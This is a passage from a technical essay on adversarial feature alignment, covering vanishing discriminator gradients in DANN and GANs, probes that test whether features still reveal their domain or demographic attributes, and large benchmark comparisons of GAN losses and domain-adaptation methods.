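*Adversarial Training for EM Classification Networks* (2020) uses $\lambda=0$ as a control. In this setting the discriminator trains as usual but its gradient does not reach the encoder, so its accuracy indicates how separable the features are without alignment. Comparing this with $\lambda=1$ on data from six domains, the paper concludes that adversarial training removed much of the domain information. The accuracy curves for $\lambda=0.5$ and $\lambda=500$ looked similar to the one for $\lambda=1$. Accuracy on the task's training data fell as $\lambda$ increased, which the paper attributes to losing features correlated with the domain. Neither the removal of domain information nor the fall in task accuracy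 would have resulted from a vanished gradient.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the encoder's adversarial gradient on PACS and found that it oscillated. They argue from theory that DANN's gradient vanishes, but the plot does not show this. They plotted the sum of the gradients, in which positive and negative entries can cancel, so the gradient's norm would be a more reliable measure of how much signal the encoder receives.

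The near-zero domain loss in Shen and colleagues' synthetic experiment implies that the loss slope vanished, but they designed the dataset to be difficult for DANN. Most of the measurements from real data come from runs that worked well enough to publish. Failed runs would be more informative, but the two speech emotion papers that mention them don't include loss curves.

### When the discriminator is too weak

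Alignment can also fail because the discriminator misses a difference that is still present. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) demonstrated this with encoders for Twitter messages. The encoders were trained to predict either a message's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while gradient reversal was meant to remove information about the author's race, gender or age. Race was inferred from whether the message was likely to be in African-American or Standard American English. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

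The encoder was a one-layer recurrent network. The discriminator, which Elazar and Goldberg call the adversary, had one hidden layer of 300 units. Its accuracy dropped to about 50% early in training and stayed there, as it would if the encoder had removed the attribute. They then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the encoder's features. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data.

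| Task and attribute | Attacker, ordinary encoder | Attacker, adversarially trained encoder | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% to 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% to 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% to 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% to 72.5% |

The attacker did better than chance in every case. For sentiment and race, its accuracy was 56.0% on features for which the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, and 59.7% on messages not used in the adversarial training. By the divergence estimate $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which runs from 0 to 2, adversarial training reduced the divergence on the original data from 0.58 to 0.24. The same estimate based on the adversary's accuracy would be about zero.

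Overfitting does not explain the gap. If the encoder and adversary had removed the attribute only from messages they had trained on, an attacker should have failed on those messages. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the original training data and tested them on the other 10%, and accuracy still ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%. A plausible explanation is that the adversary has to learn from features that keep changing as the encoder trains, while the attacker has a fixed encoder and can train for as long as necessary.

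They also looked for the source of the leak by combining parts of two encoders, one that leaked a lot of information about race and one that leaked little. The attacker reached 67.8% accuracy when the leaky encoder's recurrent layer was combined with the other encoder's word embeddings, and 59.3% with the reverse combination. Most of the information therefore came through the recurrent layer. Rare words also seem to have contributed. Messages that nearly all of ten attackers classified correctly contained rarer words than messages on which the attackers were split, perhaps because training rarely updated the encoder's representations of those words.

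Strengthening the adversary helped only partly. Hidden layers of up to 8,000 units reduced the leak for gender and age but not for race. Increasing $\lambda$ to 3 raised the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 60.2%, and at $\lambda=5$ the sentiment classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% for race, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age, but with ten the main task failed to train. Elazar and Goldberg also tried resetting the adversary every few epochs and training it before passing its gradient to the encoder. Neither improved on the other methods.

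A saturated discriminator cannot have caused this failure, because the adversary's average loss slope was at least 0.25 at about 50% accuracy. The encoder's gradient may still have been small or pointed in an unhelpful direction, since the logit slope depends on what the adversary has learned. The experiments used small text encoders and aimed to hide personal attributes, which is a stricter goal than domain adaptation. Leftover information that lets an attacker reach 56% accuracy is a serious privacy problem but might do little harm to a classifier on a new domain.

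### Testing alignment with a fresh probe

Elazar and Goldberg conclude that nobody should trust the adversary's score without checking it against a separately trained attacker. The same check works for domain adaptation, with the domain in place of the personal attribute. A new discriminator trained for this purpose is often called a probe. The test has four steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute features for equal numbers of source and target examples that adversarial training did not use.
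2. Rescale each feature to a standard spread, so that an encoder cannot pass the test by shrinking its features.
3. Train a new discriminator on some of these features, and use a second part to decide when to stop.
4. Measure its loss and accuracy on the rest, then repeat with other initial weights and larger networks.

On a large test set, the bound given earlier converts the probe's loss into a minimum for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For example, a loss of 1.0 means the divergence is at least about 0.19.

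The test is less reliable on small datasets. At chance accuracy, the standard error with $n$ test examples is $0.5/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 examples it is half a percentage point, so 56% is far above chance, but with 100 examples it is five points, and 56% could be due to chance. One of the Office-Caltech domains used by Shen and colleagues has only 157 images, which leaves very few for testing after the probe is trained on the rest.

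A probe can succeed even when the encoder is good, because the domains may contain the classes in different proportions. Suppose 80% of source pictures and 20% of target pictures show chairs, and the rest show bicycles. If an encoder separates the classes perfectly, a probe can reach 80% accuracy by answering "source" for every chair and "target" for every bicycle. Elazar and Goldberg faced a similar problem when they trained encoders on data in which race was correlated with sentiment. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, so sentiment did not help it predict race. An engineer without target labels cannot balance the classes this way and can only estimate their proportions.

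For GANs, Hazimeh and Ponomareva found some evidence that the discriminator's loss is informative without a probe. They trained three types of GAN on handwritten digits, each with 100 random settings. Discriminator losses closer to the ideal value had a moderate to strong correlation with better images. But they could check the loss against an independent measure of image quality. In domain adaptation, a probe provides the independent check on alignment, and the ideal loss is less certain because it depends on $\lambda$.

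### Telling the cases apart

The probe shows whether the domains still differ. Finding out why they do requires measuring the three factors of the encoder's gradient: the loss slope, the logit slope and the encoder Jacobian. The first two come directly from the discriminator, and *Gotta Adapt 'Em All* (2018) uses their product to analyse DANN. Dividing the size of the gradient on the encoder's parameters by the size of this product gives the Jacobian's effective contribution.

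An engineer should measure all three for individual examples, because the contributions of source and target examples can cancel in a batch average. The measurements should also exclude the factor $-\lambda$, because DANN's schedule starts $\lambda$ at zero, which would make the gradient appear to have vanished at the start of every run.

Suppose each feature has two coordinates, and the discriminator's logit is $s(z)=w_1z_1+w_2z_2$. The features are free parameters, so the encoder Jacobian has size 1 throughout. The table shows one source feature and one target feature in different situations, and the gradient each receives at $\lambda=1$.

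| Situation | Source feature | Target feature | Weights | Discriminator's loss | Loss slope | Logit slope | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanished gradient | $(1,0)$ | $(-1,0)$ | $(10,0)$ | 0.00009 | 0.000045 | 10 | 0.00045 | 100% |
| Oscillation, before a swap | $(1,0)$ | $(-1,0)$ | $(2,0)$ | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.24 | 100% |
| Oscillation, after a swap | $(-1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(2,0)$ | 4.25 | 0.88 | 2 | 1.76 | 100% |
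| Only the current discriminator fooled | $(0,1)$ | $(0,-1)$ | $(2,0)$ | 1.39 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| Discriminator has learned nothing | $(0,1)$ | $(0,-1)$ | $(0,0)$ | 1.39 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Successful alignment | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | 1.39 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

When the discriminator's gradient to the encoder has vanished, the discriminator's loss stays near zero on held-out data and a probe easily separates the domains. The loss has a tiny slope with respect to the logit, although the logit may have a large slope with respect to the features. The encoder's Jacobian is normal, which an engineer can confirm from the task gradient on source examples. If the task gradient has also vanished while the classifier still makes errors, the fault lies in the encoder or the classifier.

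When the encoder's gradient oscillates, the discriminator's loss swings widely and sometimes exceeds 1.39, the loss it would get by giving every feature a probability of 0.5. The loss slope alternates between small and large values, and the gradient repeatedly reverses direction. A probe usually does well on each saved version of the encoder. Smoothing the loss curve can hide this pattern. With a weight of 0.5 in the example, the loss would alternate between 0.95 and 1.95, and the average of 1.45 could be mistaken for alignment.

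**An encoder that fools only its current discriminator.** The loss is near 1.39 and the loss slope near 0.5, but a probe still finds a difference between the two sets of features. The gradient need not be small. In the fourth row of the table it has size 1, but it pushes the features apart along the first coordinate, where they already agree, and does not move them along the second. If the discriminator has learned nothing, the logit slope is zero and the gradient vanishes, as it does under saturation, but because of too little discriminator training instead of too much.

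When alignment succeeds, the loss is again near 1.39 and the loss slope near 0.5, and the logit slope shrinks towards zero. The overall gradient is therefore small, as it is when a discriminator saturates. A probe performs at chance, apart from any advantage it gains from different class proportions. The probe's performance is the only result in the table that distinguishes alignment from a discriminator that has learned nothing.

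Alignment can therefore succeed even when the gradient is small, and a loss near 1.39 can occur when it has failed. The loss and the probe together distinguish most cases, and the gradient's factors show what went wrong in the rest.

### A frozen-encoder experiment

The frozen-generator experiment showed that enough discriminator training removes the zero-sum gradient in an image GAN. To run the equivalent test for feature alignment, researchers could save a DANN's encoder at several points in training, freeze each copy and train a new discriminator on its features. They could then use held-out examples to measure the gradient that would reach the encoder, and split it into its three factors. The results would show whether a discriminator can saturate on real features. They would also address the doubt about the features' dimension, especially if the researchers compared a narrow bottleneck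 layer with a wide one.

That would still not show that normal training reaches this state. The same measurements would have to be taken on the original discriminator during the original training runs, including runs that fail. Kaloga and Kodrasi's French-to-German pair, on which DANN lost 25.6 points, would be a good choice. If a vanishing gradient causes such failures, the original discriminator's loss slope should fall toward zero before alignment stops, while a probe can still separate the domains. If the slope stays near 0.5 or keeps swinging, the cause is something else.

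A final step could test whether the small gradient is causing the poor alignment. Once the loss slope has collapsed, the researchers could divide the logit by a constant when computing the encoder's gradient and leave the discriminator's training unchanged. In the two-point example, dividing the logit by 10 at $w=20$ raises the gradient from 0.00000004 to 0.24 without changing its direction. If the probe's accuracy then fell and target accuracy rose, the small gradient would have been holding the encoder back. If the gradient recovered but the features still did not align, its direction would be the more likely problem.

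## Whether the remedies work for the reasons given

A remedy can raise accuracy without restoring the encoder's gradient, because most remedies change several things at once. Comparisons that change one thing at a time are a better check, and the largest come from research on GANs.

### Seven GAN losses with equal tuning

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven GAN losses on four image datasets. They also trained a variational autoencoder, an image generator with no discriminator. Nearly all the GANs used the same architecture. For each loss and dataset, they tried 100 random combinations of settings, including the learning rate and the number of discriminator updates per generator update. They then ran the combination with the best Fréchet inception distance (FID) 50 times, each from different initial weights.

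The table gives the mean FID for five of the losses and the autoencoder. Lower is better.

| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Least squares | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| Wasserstein, weight clipping | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein, gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
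| Autoencoder | 23.8 | 58.7 | 155.7 | 85.7 |

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any loss consistently beats the non-saturating one. In their table, however, the Wasserstein GAN with weight clipping has a lower mean FID than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, although the gap on MNIST is far smaller than the variation between runs. With a gradient penalty instead, the Wasserstein GAN has the best result on CelebA but the worst of any GAN on MNIST.

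The zero-sum and non-saturating GANs differ only in the generator's loss. As the theory of vanishing gradients predicts, the zero-sum GAN does worse on every dataset, by 3 to 14 points. But it also beats the autoencoder on every dataset, so its generator must have received a useful gradient for much of its training.

A zero-sum GAN with a penalty on its discriminator would show whether smoothing alone closes the gap. The study's DRAGAN, which beat the plain zero-sum GAN on all four datasets, may be that test. But the paper's list of losses gives DRAGAN a zero-sum generator loss, while its text describes it as based on the non-saturating GAN.

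Lucic and colleagues varied the settings of one architecture that they already knew to be suitable, and in this wide search no loss was significantly more stable than the others. Gulrajani and colleagues varied the architecture instead, and their penalised Wasserstein GAN trained many architectures that the standard GAN could not. The results seem to conflict, possibly because the Wasserstein GAN's reliability matters mainly for architectures that are hard to train.

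In *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018) moved to larger networks and 128-by-128-pixel images of faces and bedrooms. They combined the non-saturating, Wasserstein and least-squares losses with a gradient penalty or spectral normalisation. Spectral normalisation consistently improved image quality. The gradient penalty sometimes helped, but finding the right strength took a large search. In one comparison with the non-saturating loss, an engineer would have to try at least six combinations of settings to get an FID below 100 with the penalty, but only two to get a better result with spectral normalisation.

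Kurach and colleagues recommend the non-saturating loss with spectral normalisation when the computing budget is limited. They also note that the usual way of normalising convolutional layers does not strictly keep the discriminator's slope below 1, so the benefit does not seem to require an exact Lipschitz constraint. They left out the zero-sum loss because earlier experiments had found it worse, so their results cannot show whether spectral normalisation keeps that loss's gradient from vanishing.

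### What near-equal results rule out

Theories based only on the loss predict very large differences, such as the 20,000-fold gap between the zero-sum and non-saturating gradients for the normal distributions centred at $\pm2$. Franceschi and colleagues take the similar results after tuning as a sign that such theories do not model practice properly.

Tuning brought the other losses close to the Wasserstein GAN, which is a good argument against explanations based on the divergence. If a GAN could learn only from a distance that changes smoothly while the supports are disjoint, tuning should not have brought them so close. The losses' different gradient sizes are easier to reconcile with this result, because in a GAN Adam cancels most of a uniform difference in gradient size.

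The argument is weaker against the claim that a near-optimal discriminator passes almost no gradient under the zero-sum loss. Tuning can itself be a remedy for vanishing gradients, because a search can find settings that keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead. The best of 100 combinations is little evidence about the other 99. Lucic and colleagues also gave both networks the same learning rate, which removed one way for the discriminator to outpace the generator.

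### Whether a critic measures the Wasserstein distance

One argument for using a Wasserstein critic is that, once well trained, it provides the gradient of the Wasserstein distance. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) tested whether trained critics measure that distance.

One experiment used two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and computed the exact Wasserstein distance between them, 41.21, with a linear program. Critics were then trained with a gradient penalty for 300,000 updates to estimate this distance, whereas a critic in a GAN typically gets at most ten updates before the generator changes. Each estimate was divided by the steepest slope found, to correct for slopes above 1. The corrected estimates were about a tenth of the exact distance.

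The error has limited bearing on vanishing gradients. The critic's estimate equals the average rise in its score between the pairs of images matched by the optimal transport plan. If the estimate is a tenth of the true distance, the score rises along the lines between those pairs at an average of about a tenth of its steepest slope. The gradient towards the matched images is therefore much weaker than it should be in theory, but it has not vanished.

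Stanczuk and colleagues trained a face generator with the c-transform, which closely approximates the distance between two batches, and the faces were blurry. Training with a gradient-penalty critic, which estimates that distance less accurately, produced realistic faces. The c-transform gave worse images partly because a batch represents its distribution poorly. On average, a batch of identical copies of the average face was closer to a batch of real faces than another batch of real faces was. A generator can therefore reduce the distance between batches more by producing an average face than by matching real photographs.

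Larger batches would not be practical. For 20-dimensional normal data, Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolate that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than $10^{20}$ samples. They also tried the Sinkhorn divergence, which needs far fewer samples, and still got blurry faces. They suspect the underlying problem is measuring the distance between images pixel by pixel, since a small change in lighting can produce a larger distance than a change of subject.

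The objection about pixels does not apply directly to encoder features, because training shapes the features and the distances between them. But the objection about batches still applies, because WDGRL's critic trains on only 64 examples between encoder updates. If the critic fitted each batch closely, it could lead the encoder to pull features towards their average, which would blur the differences between classes.

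Elnekave and Weiss (2025), in *Do WGANs Succeed Because They Minimize the Wasserstein Distance?*, dispute part of this account. They gave the generator a fixed list of noise vectors, which limited it to a finite set of images, so they could compute the exact distance between that set and the training set. With a fully connected critic, 64 generated images and 1,000 training images, the GAN got almost as close to the training set as a method that minimised the distance directly. The images were blurry, as expected at that minimum. When the generator could produce as many images as the training set contained, it learned to copy the training images, which brings the distance close to zero. Ordinary alternating updates were enough, so incomplete critic training cannot fully explain the poor estimates.

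With a convolutional critic, the same generator and data gave completely different images. Suppose that the critic scores each small patch of an image and averages the results:

$$s(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}g(P_i x),$$

where $P_i x$ is the $i$-th of $n$ patches and $g$ is the patch score. The difference between the average scores of real and generated images is then the difference between the average scores of their patches. Such a critic cannot detect how the patches fit together, and Elnekave and Weiss prove that training against it minimises the Wasserstein distance between distributions of patches.

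They found the same pattern in realistic portraits. Portraits from a GAN limited to 10,000 images were more than twice as far from the training photographs as the directly optimised ones, yet the GAN's portraits were sharp and the optimised ones were blurred. Patches from their GANs matched the training patches much more closely, scoring between 0.033 and 0.058 on a version of the Wasserstein distance that takes less computation, compared with 0.099 for patches from the optimised images. Their proof does not cover the non-saturating loss, but GANs with that loss behaved similarly.

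Both papers agree that successful image GANs do not minimise the Wasserstein distance between whole images. Elnekave and Weiss also show that changing the critic's architecture can change what a GAN learns even when the loss stays the same, which supports Franceschi and colleagues' view. An alignment critic that takes a feature vector is usually fully connected, so the result about patches does not apply to it. The experiments with fully connected critics suggest that such a critic could track the Wasserstein distance between features fairly well, at least on a small dataset.

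### Alignment losses under one protocol

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, ran a similar large comparison for domain adaptation. They tried 100 random settings for each method on each of 19 pairs of domains, then averaged five runs with the best setting. All methods started from the same network, already trained on the source. They used target labels to choose the settings, so the accuracies in the table are close to the best each method could reach.

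| Method | Digits to digits on photographs | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.7% | 81.3% | 62.6% |
| DANN | 93.8% | 86.7% | 65.7% |
| Domain confusion | 84.6% | 84.6% | 63.9% |
| ADDA | 84.9% | 76.2% | 59.7% |
| CDAN | 88.1% | 85.3% | 66.0% |
| MMD | 72.4% | 85.1% | 65.0% |
| CORAL | 69.6% | 83.2% | 63.2% |
| Target nuclear norm | 63.0% | 87.1% | 68.6% |
| Target nuclear norm plus DANN | 94.5% | 87.4% | 68.3% |

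If vanishing gradients were the main obstacle, DANN's zero-sum loss should do worse than domain confusion or ADDA's swapped labels, both of which keep a large loss slope when the discriminator is confident. DANN beat both on all three datasets. ADDA also uses a separate target encoder, so comparing it with DANN doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Domain confusion is more similar to DANN, and it scored 1.8 to 9.2 points lower.

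DANN's advantage was largest on the digits, where the domains are easy to tell apart by eye. It beat MMD by 21 points and CORAL by 24, and adding it to the nuclear-norm method raised that method's accuracy from 63.0% to 94.5%. A well-tuned zero-sum discriminator therefore still trained the encoder when the inputs were obviously different. It may have helped that Musgrave and colleagues used one learning rate for all the networks in a run. In the two-point example, the loss slope never falls below 0.33 when the learning rates are equal.

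Tuning also shrank the lead of newer methods over DANN. In papers from 2021, the best method beat DANN by an average of 15.7 points on the Office-31 task with the widest gap. With equal tuning, the widest gap was 5.6 points. On Office-Home, the widest gap fell from 20.3 to 7.9 points. Researchers rarely rerun old baselines, so some of the gains they attribute to a new loss may come from comparing it with a poorly tuned DANN.

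Other comparisons give no stable ranking either. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) includes results on 12 pairs of domains from DomainNet126, a collection of photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches. With settings chosen using target labels, CDAN averaged 57.3% and DANN 57.2%, up from 50.3% without adaptation. In time-series experiments from *CPDA* (2026), the order of the methods depends on the encoder. On one dataset, CDAN scored 96.4 and DANN 85.1 with an ordinary convolutional network, but CDAN scored 81.9 and DANN 84.6 with a temporal convolutional network.

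Musgrave and colleagues did not test a domain critic like WDGRL's. The sliced Wasserstein method they tested compares the predictions of two classifiers rather than the features of two domains. The lead over DANN reported in WDGRL's own paper therefore lacks a check like theirs.

### Choosing settings without target labels

An engineer without target labels could not have chosen the settings behind these results. Of the 35 official code repositories that Musgrave and colleagues examined, 33 used target labels in some way to select models, whatever the accompanying paper stated. To measure the effect, they repeated the selection with four scores that need no target labels. DANN lost between 5.5 and 11.5 points on average, depending on the score, and domain confusion lost between 3.0 and 12.1. DANN's lead over domain confusion on the two Office datasets was only about two points, so the choice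 of score can easily reverse their ranking.

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) selected all its settings with label-free scores. The table shows target accuracy for some of its methods. DeepJDOT matches features and labels together using optimal transport, the idea behind the Wasserstein distance.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Office-31 | Office-Home | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
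| No adaptation | 85% | 77% | 58% | 54% |
| DANN | 90% | 79% | 59% | 41% |
| MMD | 86% | 75% | 56% | 53% |
| CORAL | 93% | 77% | 59% | 54% |
| DeepJDOT | 90% | 82% | 62% | 54% |

DANN no longer stands out, and on brain signals it is 13 points worse than no adaptation. Lalou and colleagues describe it as hard to validate. DeepJDOT does better, which fits the case for the Wasserstein distance, but DeepJDOT's use of labels could also explain the gain. The results for these deep networks come from a single split of the data. For each method, Lalou and colleagues also reported whichever score gave the highest average target accuracy, so the results still reflect a little information from the target labels.

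The scores are generally poor predictors of target accuracy. Across all the methods in the benchmark, most of which do not train a deep network, three of the six scores had almost no correlation with target accuracy (0.06 or less). The best, at 0.71, was circular validation, which adapts a model to the target, uses the predicted labels to adapt back to the source and checks the result against the true source labels. It required too much computation to use with the deep networks. In the DomainNet126 benchmark, too, adapted models chosen with even the best label-free scores were often less accurate than models with no adaptation.

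*XPASS-Vis* (2026), a study of how people judge images, sets DANN's schedule so that the discriminator's accuracy stays around 50%. This excludes runs in which the discriminator reliably tells the domains apart, so the resulting accuracies cannot be used to tell how often the gradient would otherwise vanish. The rule may also favour a discriminator that is too weak. Kaloga and Kodrasi judged each setting by a single run, so their speech results may partly reflect luck.

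### Weighing the explanations

The best evidence that a remedy works by restoring the gradient comes from comparing zero-sum and non-saturating GANs, which differ only in the generator's loss. Results from feature alignment count against this explanation. Domain confusion did worse than DANN in the large comparison, and swapped labels did worse than the zero-sum loss in Chadha and Andreopoulos's experiments. Restoring the gradient may therefore matter more for image generators than for encoders, whose features have fewer dimensions and often overlap from the start.

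Smoother discriminators better explain much of the progress in GANs. Stanczuk and colleagues found that strictly limiting the discriminator's slope helped a non-saturating GAN as well as a Wasserstein GAN on a toy problem, in line with Fedus and colleagues' results for gradient penalties. The non-saturating loss already keeps its slope when the discriminator is confident, so smoothing is unlikely to have helped by restoring that slope. It more likely improved the gradient's direction or kept the gradient from growing too large. There is less evidence from feature alignment, where the modest gains from label smoothing could have several causes.

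Improving the training dynamics can also raise accuracy, as Acuna and colleagues' Runge-Kutta solver seems to have done for DANN. A better solver cannot restore a vanished gradient, so DANN's gradient was probably not negligible in those runs.

Tuning accounts for a large part of the published differences, but it is not quite an alternative to the other explanations, because a good learning rate or alignment weight has to work through the gradient, the discriminator or the dynamics. A gradient penalty can also affect all three.

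### An ablation that could separate them

Researchers could pair each of three encoder losses (zero-sum, swapped labels and domain confusion) with two discriminators, one with a gradient penalty between the features and one without. They would run each of the six combinations twice, once with a slow discriminator and once with a fast one. *EmoPhone* (2026), a benchmark for recognising emotions from phones and wearable sensors, uses one shared network for its adaptation methods so that differences in results mainly reflect the algorithm. A decisive test would also have to keep the starting weights, the order of the data, the number of updates, the number of settings tried and the rule for choosing among them the same.

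During training, the researchers would record the loss slope, the logit slope and the size of the alignment gradient relative to the task gradient. After training, they would measure target accuracy and train a new probe on the features. They would repeat the experiment with enough different initial weights to estimate the variation between runs. They should report results for settings selected with target labels and for settings selected without them, because a remedy may raise the best possible accuracy or only make good settings easier to find.

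These measurements would still only show that a larger gradient and higher accuracy occur together. To test whether the larger gradient causes the higher accuracy, researchers could exchange the gradient sizes. They would scale the zero-sum alignment gradient up to the size recorded at the same step with swapped labels and, in a separate run, scale the swapped-label gradient down to the zero-sum size. The scaling should apply to the gradient of the whole batch, because scaling each example's gradient separately would turn one loss into the other.

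If the enlarged zero-sum gradient matched the accuracy of swapped labels, and the reduced swapped-label gradient lost its advantage, gradient size would explain the advantage. If swapped labels kept their advantage at the smaller size, the way they weight the examples would be a more likely explanation. If a remedy helps just as much in the runs with a slow discriminator, where the loss slope stays near 0.5 throughout, it must be doing something other than restoring a vanished gradient.
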